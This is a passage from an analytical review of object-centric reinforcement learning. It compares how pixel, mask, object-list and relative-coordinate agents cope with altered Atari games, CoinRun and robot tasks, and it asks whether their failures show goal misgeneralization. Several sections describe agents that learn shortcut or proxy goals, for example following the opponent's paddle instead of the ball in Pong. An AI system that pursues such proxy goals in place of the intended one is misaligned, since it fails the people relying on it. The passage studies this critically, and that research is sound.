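The main tests covered 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games and received no further training. To compare scores across games, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues calculated the change in performance as

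C = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the agent's score in the original game and R is the score of an agent that acts at random. M′ and R′ are the same scores in the altered game. A value of 0 means no change, and −100% means that the agent now does no better than chance. Subtracting the random scores matters because some changes affect how many points are on offer. In *Asterix*, replacing the hero with his friend Obelix raises the random agent's score from 219 to 2,063.

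### Are the altered games easier for people?

The argument depends on the changes being easy to handle, so the researchers tested this on volunteers recruited online. Of the 160 people who completed the study, they analysed 128, after excluding participants who had stopped playing or had technical problems, among others. (One passage in the paper gives 134 participants, but the description of the set-up and the appendix both give 128.)

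Each person played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. In *Frostbite*, where the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, the average rose from 1,373 to 7,540 when the blocks stood still. In *Kangaroo*, it rose from 460 to 2,431 without the monkeys and their coconuts.

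Human players' scores fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the change replaced two banks with police cars, and by about a third in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it replaced the maze. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues suggest that the *Ms. Pac-Man* players were tired or had learned safe routes that didn't work in the new maze, which would mean that they had learned a shortcut too.

Players always played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of the smaller gains, such as the rise from 8 to 10 points in *Breakout*. Practice is less likely to explain the fivefold gain in *Frostbite*. The averages are also imprecise because each game had only about eight players.

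The study reasonably supports the claim that most of these changes don't make the games harder for people. It is weaker as a comparison of how people and agents cope with surprises, because the game instructions could describe the change. A sample page for *Freeway*, the road-crossing game, stated that all the cars had stopped. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' networks stayed fixed.

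### Pixel agents that lose an easier game

All the pixel agents did worse on average in the altered games, and some tiny changes had large effects. In the original *Boxing*, the six types of pixel agent averaged between 77 and 99 points, but all six averages fell below zero when HackAtari coloured their boxer red. In *Space Invaders*, moving the protective shields three pixels to the right reduced the score of DQN, an early and widely used Atari algorithm, from 4,173 to 475. People scored slightly higher with the shields moved than in the original game.

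IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game at once, coped best among the pixel agents. Its average score in the altered games stayed above that of professional game testers, but its performance dropped by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people had also played. Its average could stay above the testers' despite these losses because it often started far above human level. In *Breakout*, its score fell by about 75%, from 303 to 76, when the paddle and ball turned red, but 76 is still more than twice the testers' 30.5 points in the original game.

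It is unclear what made IMPALA more robust. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues suggest several features of its training algorithm, but they also write that it used a more complex network than the other agents. Their appendix, however, describes a similar network for the pixel agents trained with PPO, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the network.

Some results also depend on details that seem unimportant. Two variations of *Freeway* stop all the cars, but in different places. The pixel PPO agent averaged 39 points in one and 8 in the other, while IMPALA averaged 11 and 35. Testing on one altered version is therefore not enough to establish whether an agent can handle stationary cars.

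When the flying enemies in *Star Gunner* stopped moving, DQN's score rose about fourfold and IMPALA's about fivefold, but the PPO agent lost most of its points. Pixel agents can benefit from an easier game if the change preserves what they rely on.

### Object lists and decision trees

If pixel agents fail because they rely on surface details, replacing the pixels with a list of objects should help, at least when only those details change. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested several object-based agents, all trained with PPO. OCAtari gave one of them a list of the objects' positions, sizes and categories in the last two frames, which the agent processed with an ordinary neural network.

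They also tested SCoBots, the decision-tree agents from *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. These agents also have a relational prior, because they use readable relations between objects.

The table gives average scores before and after each change, for four games that differ in how well object structure helped.

| Game and change | People | Pixels (PPO) | Object list | SCoBots |
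|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| *Freeway*, all cars stop | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| *Frostbite*, ice blocks stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
| *Bank Heist*, police replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |

Colour changes had little effect on the object-based agents, partly because the prior prevents them from relying on colour. They receive only a list of object positions, sizes and categories, which stays the same when a ball turns red, provided that the software still recognises the ball.

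There is no such guarantee when objects behave differently. Both object-based agents' scores collapsed in *Frostbite*, although the change should have made the jumps easier. In *Freeway*, when the cars stood still, the agent with the object list went from 31 points to 0, a worse result than the pixel agent's. The object-list agent may have learned to time its crossing by the cars' movement, and so never set off, but we can't confirm this from the scores.

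SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of the agents tested, at 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. They were the only agents in the table that benefited from the stationary cars. But the percentage drop doesn't measure how well an agent played to begin with. In *Breakout*, SCoBots kept all 21 of their points, but this is fewer than the testers' 30.5 and far below the pixel agent's original score of 391.

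The SCoBots' advantage could come from the relations, the decision tree or concept pruning, in which a person removes misleading concepts from the input. The paper describes the SCoBots it tested only as pretrained models supplied by their developers, and doesn't state whether anyone had pruned their inputs. If someone had, part of the advantage might come from that person's knowledge of the games rather than from object structure. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare pruned and unpruned SCoBots, and give the same relations to a neural network instead of a tree.

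### Masks that hide the background

An object list replaces the image entirely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less drastic method, OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), which keeps the image but hides everything that isn't an object.

A detector first draws a rectangular box around each object. Let xₚ be the brightness of pixel p, and let mₚ be 1 if the pixel lies inside a box and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest version gives the agent the image mₚxₚ, in which the objects look as usual and the background is black. An ordinary convolutional network then processes the last four such images. The researchers compared four versions:

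- Object masks, just described, keep the appearance of each object.
- Binary masks use mₚ alone, so every object becomes a white rectangle.
- Class masks fill each rectangle with a shade that indicates the object's category.
- Planes give each category its own black-and-white image, for example one for the ball and another for the paddles.

All four masks preserve the objects' places in the image, so the network can still use absolute positions. OCCAM could work with a learned detector, but in these experiments the boxes came from OCAtari. The results therefore indicate how well masks work when detection is very reliable, not how well they would work with a robot's camera.

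Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues trained agents on 12 games for 40 million frames, with three random seeds for each type of input. In the original games, masked agents generally matched or outperformed the pixel agent. The next table gives the agents' average scores before and after some of the changes to the games. Its pixel and object-list agents are different agents from those in the previous table, with different scores.

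| Game and change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*, red player and blue opponent | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 97 → 97 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| *Breakout*, paddle and ball turn red | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 271 → 289 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| *Amidar*, warriors become pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 449 → 526 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |
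| *River Raid*, river becomes straight | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 8,160 → 2,833 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, new maze | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 4,549 → 384 | 7,188 → 264 | 1,697 → 73 |
| *Freeway*, all cars stop | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 32 → 5 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
| Pong, Lazy Enemy | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 8 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |

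When colours changed in *Boxing* and *Breakout*, hiding the background helped, but agents with object masks still lost points because they could see the objects' colours. Binary masks discard those colours, and agents using them lost almost no points.

Sorting objects into categories brought a new risk. In *Amidar*, a maze game, replacing the enemy warriors with pigs hardly affected the agents with binary masks, which show both as white rectangles, but the agent with planes lost about four fifths of its score. A likely reason is that the software treats pigs as a separate category, so the enemies moved to a plane where the network had rarely or never encountered them. The agents with class masks also coped, perhaps because the rectangles would change shade but stay in the same image.

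In *River Raid*, the masks remove information the agents need. The player flies a jet along a river and must avoid the banks, which the masks hide because they count as background. The masked agents still did well in the original game, since they could learn the course of the river by playing. When HackAtari replaced it with a straight river of constant width, they lost about two thirds of their score, while the pixel agent lost 15%. The masked agents relied on a memorised route because their input contained no direct information about the banks.

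But an agent that can see the background may not use it. The pixel agent in *Ms. Pac-Man* could see the walls and still lost about 95% of its score in the new maze. The masked agents, which couldn't see the walls, did about as badly.

Hiding the skier's orientation made almost no difference in the original *Skiing*, perhaps because the agent can infer it from the skier's movement over four frames. Whether a discarded detail matters thus depends on whether the agent can recover it from the rest of the input, both in the original game and after the change.

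### Why masks helped in Pong

The Lazy Enemy results are the most relevant to whether agents choose misleading or useful features, because both the ball and the opponent remain in the input. All the masked agents outscored the pixel agent, but the agent with the object list lost every point. Object structure can therefore reduce or increase an agent's reliance on a shortcut, depending on its form.

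Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues attribute the masks' success to a combination of two biases. The masks draw attention to objects, and a convolutional network favours relations between nearby things. The ball is close to the agent's paddle when it bounces off it, so this network should readily learn to use the ball. An object list gives the ball no such advantage, because the ball's height and the opponent's height are each a single number.

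This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The pixel agent also had a convolutional network, and Pong has little background to hide, so the two kinds of input differ less than in most games. The masks might have helped by making the small ball easier to see against black, rather than by representing objects.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers repeated the tests with a 25% chance that the console repeats the agent's previous action. Against the lazy opponent, the agent with object masks then scored 12 instead of 20, the one with planes 17 instead of 12, and the one with class masks only 3. The masks still outperformed pixels trained with PPO, but their order changed. C51, which also uses pixels, scored 18 in the original test and 1 in the repeat, so even an agent without object structure can sometimes cope with the lazy opponent.

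The pixel agent fails even though pixels contain the information it needs. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues report that in the earlier HackAtari experiments, pixel agents trained directly on the altered versions of Pong did as well as on the original. The network can therefore represent a policy that works against a lazy opponent, but training on the original game doesn't reliably produce it.

### Scores without a choice of goals

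Blüml, Tatai and colleagues conclude from the drops in performance that the agents learned misaligned policies, which choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The evidence for shortcuts is strong in some games, but most of the alterations, such as turning a boxer red, don't introduce a recognisable proxy goal. An agent that never gets its chicken across a road full of parked cars may be unable to handle the change, which would be a loss of skill rather than goal misgeneralization.

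A change that makes a game easier for people can also produce images or object lists unlike any in the network's training. In training, all the cars in *Freeway* move, so even an agent that had learned to reach the other side might fail when they all stand still. The human scores make it unlikely that the task itself became harder, but they can't rule out this kind of failure.

*Kangaroo* comes closest to offering two goals. The player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to her joey and can punch monkeys on the way. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues write that agents put fighting before the rescue, which they treat as a sign of misalignment. But the game gives points for both. If the designers wanted only the rescue, the reward was wrong, which is a different problem from goal misgeneralization.

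The altered version can't resolve this question either, because it removes the monkeys. The six types of pixel agent, which had averaged between about 6,000 and 14,000 points, scored between 0 and 81. These scores indicate that the agents rarely reached the joey or collected fruit, but not whether they were searching for monkeys, following a memorised route or standing still.

Researchers could use the same software for a more informative test. They could choose a game in which one object earns the reward and another always lies beside it in training, then separate the two without changing the obstacles. Because the game's score would count only visits to the rewarded object, they would need to record which object each agent approaches, as Langosco and colleagues did with the gem and the line.

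## Positions relative to a chosen object

The object-list agents in the altered Atari games received positions in screen coordinates, measured from a fixed point such as the top left corner. To work out how far away the ball is, such an agent has to learn to subtract one position from another correctly everywhere on the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, did the subtraction in advance. Their encoding, Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor (ORCA), measures every position from one chosen object, the anchor. In Atari games this is usually the figure or paddle that the agent controls.

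### Subtracting the anchor

Let object i have attributes cᵢ, such as its type, a position pᵢ and a velocity vᵢ, and let p_a and v_a be the position and velocity of the anchor. For every object, the agent receives

[cᵢ, R(pᵢ − p_a), R(vᵢ − v_a)].

The rotation R turns the scene until the anchor faces a fixed direction. The player objects in Atari have no meaningful heading, so R does nothing there and only the subtraction remains. The anchor stays in the list, with a position and velocity of zero.

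In *Asterix*, the hero collects objects such as cauldrons on several platforms. A cauldron five steps to his right has different screen coordinates on each platform but the same coordinates relative to him, so the agent has to learn the correct response only once.

Shifting the whole scene adds the same amount to pᵢ and p_a, which cancels in the subtraction. Turning the whole scene also turns the anchor's heading, and R cancels the turn. Two scenes that differ only by a shift or a turn therefore produce the same input, and any policy that uses this input chooses its actions with the same probabilities in both. The encoding also keeps the relations between the other objects, because subtracting one relative position from another gives the offset between the two objects.

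Derstroff and colleagues' agent, ORBiT (Object-Relative inductive-Bias Transformer), combines this encoding with a transformer, a network of self-attention layers like those in Zambaldi and colleagues' agent. The network averages its results over all objects before choosing an action, so the order of the objects has no effect and their number can vary.

### Scores on the original and altered games

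To separate the effect of the coordinates from that of the network, Derstroff and colleagues trained a transformer and a simpler fully connected network, each once with absolute and once with relative coordinates. They took the object positions from the console's memory. The baseline was a convolutional network trained on pixels. All the agents learned with PPO on 13 games, for 40 million frames and with five random seeds.

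The human-normalized score in the table is 0 for random play and 1 for a human tester. The table combines results with an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results. The last two columns give the drop in performance when the picture shifts on the screen and when HackAtari alters the game, both without further training.

| Agent | Human-normalized score | Loss after a shift | Loss on altered games |
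|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative (ORBiT) | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |
| Fully connected, absolute | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Fully connected, relative | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |

With absolute coordinates, both object-based agents did worse than the pixel agent on the original games, and their performance dropped far more on the altered ones. Clean object positions gave an advantage over pixels only when the researchers measured them relative to a chosen object.

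The transformer gained much more from relative coordinates than the fully connected network did, largely because of a few games. In *Asterix*, the transformer's average score rose from 10,848 to 213,542, while the fully connected network's barely changed. In *Boxing*, the transformer scored −11 with absolute coordinates and 90 with relative ones, but the fully connected network scored over 90 with either.

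The shift results mostly confirm the mathematics. Relative coordinates don't change when everything moves together, so the small losses in those rows are due to chance. The altered games are more informative because the theorem doesn't cover them. The next table gives average scores before and after four of the ten changes.

| Game and change | Pixels | Fully connected, absolute | Fully connected, relative | Transformer, absolute | ORBiT |
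|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent hidden | 17 → 17 | 18 → −19 | 18 → 18 | 18 → −20 | 13 → 14 |
| *Freeway*, all cars stop | 32 → 32 | 31 → 0 | 32 → 32 | 31 → 8 | 32 → 32 |
| *Frostbite*, ice blocks stand still | 285 → 46 | 516 → 32 | 288 → 168 | 258 → 118 | 261 → 215 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, new maze | 3,907 → 466 | 2,399 → 128 | 3,643 → 241 | 217 → 413 | 2,449 → 214 |

ORBiT lost about 91% of its score in the new *Ms. Pac-Man* maze, but only 4% overall. The overall figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the worst quarter of the results, so very large losses in one or two of the ten games hardly affect it. The pixel agent also had only two such losses, in *Frostbite* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. The fully connected agent with absolute coordinates lost more than 90% in five games, too many for the mean to leave out.

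In Pong, the agents with absolute coordinates seem to have learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, since they lost nearly every point once it was hidden. The agents with relative coordinates kept their scores when the opponent disappeared. The reason isn't obvious, because ORCA subtracts the height of the agent's paddle from both the ball's height and the opponent's, so the opponent's position is as good a hint about the ball as it was in absolute coordinates.

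Hiding the opponent may also be an easier test than Lazy Enemy, because an agent that copes without seeing the opponent might still be misled by one that stands still. Derstroff and colleagues did not test their agents on Lazy Enemy.

### Why object lists looked better in 2025

The studies used different changes, which explains most of the apparent conflict between these results and the 2025 tests by Blüml and colleagues. In those tests, the object-based agents generally adapted better than the pixel agent trained with PPO.

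The earlier comparison of object-based and pixel agents covered 15 changes, including new colours in *Boxing* and *Breakout* that hurt pixel agents but not agents given object lists. None of the ten changes in the 2026 study is a simple recolouring, so its pixel agent wasn't tested on the changes where pixel agents had done worst. Only four of the ten also appear in the 2025 study, and only one of those, in *Frostbite*, was among the 15.

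On three of the four shared changes, the pixel agents behaved much the same in both years. They lost most of their points in *Frostbite* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, and none in *Amidar* when pigs replaced the warriors. But in *Boxing* with the fighters' positions switched, the pixel agent's score fell from 99 to 57 in 2025 and only from 92 to 91 in 2026.

The two studies' results for plain object lists also agree where they can be compared. In both, a fully connected network with absolute positions scored 0 in *Freeway* when the cars stopped and lost over 90% of its points in *Frostbite*. The pixel agents' *Freeway* scores differed between the studies, but the cars also stopped in different places, which had already affected scores in 2025.

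The SCoBots, which held up best in the 2025 study, used relations between objects, so they resemble the relative agents in the 2026 study more than the absolute ones. Both studies are therefore consistent with the view that an object list protects an agent from changes in appearance, but that the agent needs some relational prior to cope with changes in how objects behave. Even with such a prior, it may fail, as the SCoBots did in *Frostbite*.

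The two studies also measured losses differently. Before calculating the percentage lost, Blüml and colleagues subtract the random-play score from each score, while Derstroff and colleagues subtract the lowest possible score. Suppose random play earns 100 points, the lowest possible score is 0, and an agent drops from 300 to 100. The loss is 100% by the first method and 67% by the second. The second method generally makes the 2026 losses look smaller, but it is unlikely to explain why pixels overtook absolute object lists.

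Training differed too. The 2025 pixel agent trained for 200 million frames, five times as long as the 2026 one, and played some games much better. Determining how much each difference matters would require training all these agents equally and testing them on all the changes.

### Choosing the anchor

A person chooses the anchor, the object from which positions are measured, for each game. Derstroff and colleagues recommend the object whose relations to the rest of the scene matter most for the agent's decisions. They chose the ball in a simulation of table football where the agent controls eleven figures. ORBiT, which uses positions relative to the ball, conceded 73 of 50,000 goals when it played against the same transformer with absolute coordinates.

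A game called Tag tests how much the choice matters. The agent steers a player around a square arena with sides of length 10 and earns a reward for catching a target that tries to get away. Five distractors move like the target and differ from it only in type. Two landmarks never move. Because the objects have headings, ORCA also rotates the scene here and corrects the velocities for the anchor's turning.

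The researchers trained new agents for each anchor and counted catches in 500 steps.

| Positions measured from | Transformer | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Fixed point of the arena (absolute) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Positions measured from a landmark don't change when the whole scene shifts, so the invariance theorem applies to them as it does to positions measured from the player. But a landmark never moves, so these positions are absolute coordinates with a different origin, and the agents learned about as little from them as from ordinary absolute coordinates. The benefit must come from measuring positions from an object that matters to the task, not from the invariance alone.

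These numbers measure how well the agents learned to play, not which of two goals they learned. The target and the distractors moved separately throughout training and only the target earned a reward, so chasing a distractor was never a proxy goal in the sense used here. When the number of distractors changed to anything from 0 to 10 after training, ORBiT still made about 22 catches. This is good evidence that it pursued the target, but the training reward had already distinguished the target from the distractors.

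Tag would test for goal misgeneralization if the target always stayed beside one landmark in training and was moved away from it at test time. With the player as anchor, the agent would receive the positions of the target and the landmark relative to the player, and following either would lead it to the reward during training.

The earlier example of a coin and a wall on a line has the same problem. Both of its inputs were distances from the agent, so the agent was already the anchor, and the two goals were still tied. In that example, a different anchor can break the tie. If positions are measured from the coin, the inputs are the agent's offset from the coin and the wall's offset from the coin. The second is 0 in every training level because the coin lies at the wall, so training never changes its weight, which stays at its starting value of 0. The first weight has to be −1. In the test,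 with the agent at 4, the coin at 2 and the wall at 10, the sum is

−1 × (4 − 2) + 0 × (10 − 2) = −2,

and the agent turns back for the coin. With the wall as anchor, the same reasoning gives +6, and the agent heads for the wall.

This example is only arithmetic, and its result depends on the starting weights. If the second weight starts at 0.5 instead of 0, the sum is +2 and the agent goes the wrong way even with the coin as anchor. The example still suggests that the choice of anchor can favour one goal over another, but a designer who chooses the coin must already know that the coin is the goal.

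### How landmarks bring positions back

An agent that knows only relative positions might seem unable to pursue a fixed place, such as the corner of a maze. But a single object that never moves is enough to make this possible. Let p_L be the position of such a landmark and g the place in question. The direction from the anchor to g is

g − p_a = (p_L − p_a) + (g − p_L).

The first term on the right is the landmark's relative position, which is in the agent's input. The second is a constant that the network can learn. The network then needs only one addition to compute "go to this place". Where mazes vary in size, the outer walls can serve as landmarks, as in the maze-corner argument.

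ORCA discards the anchor's absolute position. Derstroff and colleagues write that this does little harm in most of their environments because static objects can serve as landmarks. Landmarks help when an agent needs to know where it is, but they also once again let it learn proxy goals based on position.

An agent doesn't necessarily use the landmarks it receives. When the researchers removed both landmarks from Tag after training, ORBiT still made 21.9 catches. The target had appeared all over the arena in training, so no fixed place had predicted the reward. In the original maze task, the cheese was always in the same corner, so an agent would have much more reason to use a landmark.

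Removing every landmark would be a stricter prior, but it could make the agent less skilled. In Pong, ORBiT scored 13 and the absolute transformer scored 18, and Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the game is harder without absolute positions. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fully connected network also scored 18 with relative coordinates.

### The camera in CoinRun

CoinRun offers some evidence of how a relative frame affects goals, because its camera follows the agent. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark*, the collection of games that includes the later version of CoinRun, can either centre the image on the agent or show the full level. The documentation of EnvPool, software that runs these games, lists the centred view as the default. The original CoinRun probably had a moving camera too, since *Understanding RL Vision* describes it as a side-scrolling game.

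If Langosco and colleagues kept the default view, which is centered on the character, a coin three steps to the character's right always appeared at the same place in the image. Their agents still learned to run to the end of the level, so if they had this view, seeing positions relative to the character did not by itself prevent goal misgeneralization.

Their behaviour is also what one would expect from such a frame. A centred image has no fixed coordinate for the end of the level, but an agent can keep moving right without one, and it can see the wall once it gets close.

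With the centred image, unlike with ORCA, the agent still has to find the coin among the pixels. Jumper, another game in the collection, displays a compass with the direction and distance to the carrot that the agent must reach, but CoinRun has no such display. An ORCA list would give the coin's offset directly, which might make the coin easier to learn than it was in the image. The list would give the wall's offset just as directly if the wall counted as an object.

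## Objects discovered from pixels

The object-based Atari agents received object positions read from the console's memory, so objects were rarely missing or misplaced. An agent with only a camera has to discover the objects itself, and it can fail even when every object is in plain view. The object finder may divide the scene badly, for instance by putting the coin and the wall in the same slot, or it may find the coin but describe it differently from one moment to the next. Most experiments on these problems, like the tests on altered Atari games, measure success rather than which goal an agent pursues.

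### Which changes confuse an object finder

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, trained four models that discover objects in images, including slot attention, on five datasets of computer-generated images, then tested them on altered images. In some tests, they gave a single object a new colour, shape or texture. In others, they changed the whole image by cropping it, covering part of it with a grey square or including more objects than the training images had contained.

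To check whether the slots still held useful information, the researchers trained small networks to read each object's properties, such as colour and shape, from its slot. When one object was unusual, the finders still separated the scene well, and the networks could still read the other objects' properties. Changes to the whole image could cause the finders to merge separate objects and make the property predictions much worse, depending on the finder and the change.

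This study has no agent, so it can show only whether a policy would receive usable objects, not whether an agent's goal changed or it lost a skill. Its results may not apply to the coin task, although they look encouraging because moving the coin changes only one object. In all five image collections, the properties of different objects were independent, whereas in CoinRun's training levels the coin is always beside the wall. A model that learns to find objects by reconstructing images might put the coin and wall in one slot, because describing them together is efficient when they always appear together. This is a conjecture, and Dittadi and colleagues couldn't test it with images of independent objects.

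### Early agents with patches and slots

*Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game Crafter* (Stanić, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested agents in a game similar to Minecraft. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies, and the score reflects how often it unlocks each of 22 achievements. The researchers drew four differently coloured versions of common objects, such as trees, cows and zombies. One version dominated the training levels, and only the other three appeared in the test. The table gives the average test scores of five agents over ten seeds.

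| Share of the dominant version in training | Convolutional network | Larger convolutional network | Larger network with memory | Attention over patches | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| 97% | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 7.3 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

Stanić and colleagues highlight the 9.9 in the first row, which they compare with the 8.6 and 9.2 of the two convolutional networks without memory. But the network with memory scored 9.8 without any object structure, and a difference of 0.1 is too small to be meaningful when scores vary by about 0.8 between seeds. The agent that scored 9.9 also applied attention to a fixed grid of image patches, much as Zambaldi and colleagues' agent did in Box-World, rather than discovering objects. The agent with slots did worse than the larger convolutional network in the first row. Its best result is in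 the second row, where it scored slightly higher than the network with memory.

Having to discover objects seems to have hurt the agent's performance in Crafter. In the original version of the game, the slot agent scored 10.0 when its slots attended to patches 16 pixels wide, but only 6.9 when they attended to single pixels and the agent had to learn which pixels belonged together. Making the slots compete, as slot attention does, lowered the score from 10.0 to 7.1. The researchers suspect that patches helped because all objects in Crafter are the same size, so a patch can match an object. This can't be the full explanation, because a square of the game's map is only about 7 pixels wide in the image, yet the agent scored only 7.2 with patches 8 pixels wide.

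Lower scores in these tests indicate lost skill rather than goal misgeneralization, because the training levels offered no second goal that earned the same reward. An agent that no longer recognises a cow in a new colour can't eat it. For agents that saw none of the new versions in training, Stanić and colleagues attribute the remaining success to chance and to objects that kept their appearance, such as water.

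Yoon and colleagues trained their object finders before training the agents, so the agents didn't have to learn what an object is while learning to act. They then tested the trained agents with colours that had not appeared in training. When the task was to reach a blue square, only the distractors changed colour, and success rates stayed fairly stable with or without slots. Finding the odd one out required comparing the new colours, and every agent that had done better than chance at this task became much worse.

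The agent that received the true list of objects fell furthest, from almost 100% to between 2% and 30%. Its list represented each type of object as a number, so a new colour introduced a number that was absent from training. The agents with discovered slots coped better in most of these tests, probably because the slot for a square in a new colour still resembles the slots for other squares, whereas a new number has no such resemblance to the old ones. Replacing the warriors with pigs in *Amidar* had caused similar trouble for the Atari agent that received each category of object in a separate image.

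These tasks come closer to revealing a changed goal, because an episode ends when the agent touches a wrong object. But the researchers report only success rates, not which objects the agents touched. Also, in the blue-square task, a distractor could be blue or square but not both, so the training reward already ruled out the goals "go to anything blue" and "go to any square".

### Object vectors that change near contact

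More recent work often combines discovered objects with a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change after each action. The agent can then practise on these predictions instead of real experience. DreamerV3, a widely used agent with a world model, represents the scene as a whole rather than as separate objects.

In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built a world model, DLPWM, that learns objects from pixels without labels. It describes each object by separate numbers for its position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. The researchers expected this separation to help a policy handle new combinations of familiar features. They created a robot task with three shapes (cube, ring and L-profile) and three colours, trained the model on seven of the nine shape-colour combinations and kept the other two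 for testing.

DLPWM reconstructed the unseen combinations well. On a measure of visible differences between images, where lower is better, its error was 0.064 for unseen combinations and 0.066 for familiar ones. DreamerV3's errors were 0.096 and 0.102. The object-based model produced better images, but neither model had a higher error on unseen combinations than on familiar ones, so the test provides little evidence that representing objects helped with generalization. When predicting 15 steps ahead on unseen combinations, both models had an error of 0.118.

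The policies were less successful. Ferraro and colleagues trained them to lift a cube, with rewards for reaching, grasping and lifting it. One policy combined the object vectors with a graph network and the other with a transformer. Both learned to reach the cube within the first 100,000 steps but had trouble grasping and lifting it, and both did worse than DreamerV3. Each curve comes from only two seeds, so the size of the gap is uncertain, although both policies had trouble at the same stage, which is somewhat reassuring.

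The researchers then examined 39 moments of contact between the robot arm and an object. The object's vector should have stayed the same until the arm moved the object, but the numbers for position, size and appearance began to shift up to ten frames earlier, when the arm was only close. A policy that relies on these numbers might aim the gripper at a place where the cube isn't. The model also occasionally assigned vectors to the wrong objects.

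Ferraro and colleagues think that this drift explains the poor grasping, but they haven't yet corrected it and trained the policies again. They propose to give the policy a running average of each vector alongside the current one:

z̄ₜ = λz̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)zₜ.

With λ = 0.9, for example, a disturbance that lasts one frame reaches the average at a tenth of its strength, while one that lasts ten frames reaches it at about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Averaging should therefore work better against brief errors than against drift that builds up as the arm approaches. A larger λ would suppress more of the drift, but the average would lag further behind real movements.

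This experiment can't show whether the policies' goals changed. The policies went to the right object but failed at the task they had trained on, so they lacked skill. The researchers also didn't test any policy on the unseen shapes and colours, although they had designed the environment to allow it.

### Better slots and better plans

If poor object vectors hold agents back, better ones should help. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, tested this on two simulated tasks. In PushT, a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a given position, and in the other task a robot arm has to move a cube. The researchers trained world models on recorded demonstrations, but no policy. A planner generates 300 action sequences, uses the model to predict where each would lead, keeps the best 30 and generates new ones similar to those, for 30 rounds. The best sequence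 is the one with the lowest cost,

J = (1/K) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − zₖ*‖²,

where ẑₖ is the predicted content of slot k and zₖ\* its content in the desired final state.

To vary slot quality, they saved the object finder at several stages of training and built a world model on each version. In PushT, planning success was strongly correlated with two measures of how cleanly the slots separated the objects (r = 0.96 and 0.94), although it levelled off once the slots were good. Cleaner separation may not have caused the improvement, because an object finder trained for longer may also encode positions more accurately.

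The success rate was 84.7% with the finished finder and 74.7% with an older one, whose slots often split objects or mixed them with the background. Giving the model the disc's own position and training it to predict hidden slots made up for the older finder's poor slots, raising the success rate to 85.3%.

Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed the colours, sizes and shapes in PushT, and in the cube task also the lighting and camera angle. They compared the slot model with two models that don't separate objects:

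- DINO-WM makes its predictions for a grid of image patches, which it describes with the features of a large pretrained image network. The slot model builds on similar features.
- LeWM describes the whole image with a single vector and learns everything from the task's own images.

When objects in PushT changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour was difficult for all three, and all three failed with new object shapes, which also change how objects behave on contact. In the cube task, the slot model and DINO-WM were about equally robust, but this task is less informative because random actions succeed 48% of the time. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from the pretrained features, with the object representation adding a little in PushT.

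These failures occur because the finder, the model or the planner has become less accurate. They can't come from a learned wrong goal, because the planner is given the desired final state and the model only predicts what actions will do. The design avoids the usual way goal misgeneralization arises, but someone has to specify the final state each time, which a reward-trained agent doesn't require.

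According to Nazirjonov and colleagues, earlier studies of object-centric world models had tested control only in situations like those in training. One model, Dyn-O, did run on unseen levels of the Procgen games, which include CoinRun, but its developers reported only how realistic its predicted images were. Their results therefore don't show whether an agent would go for the coin.

### Learning which objects matter

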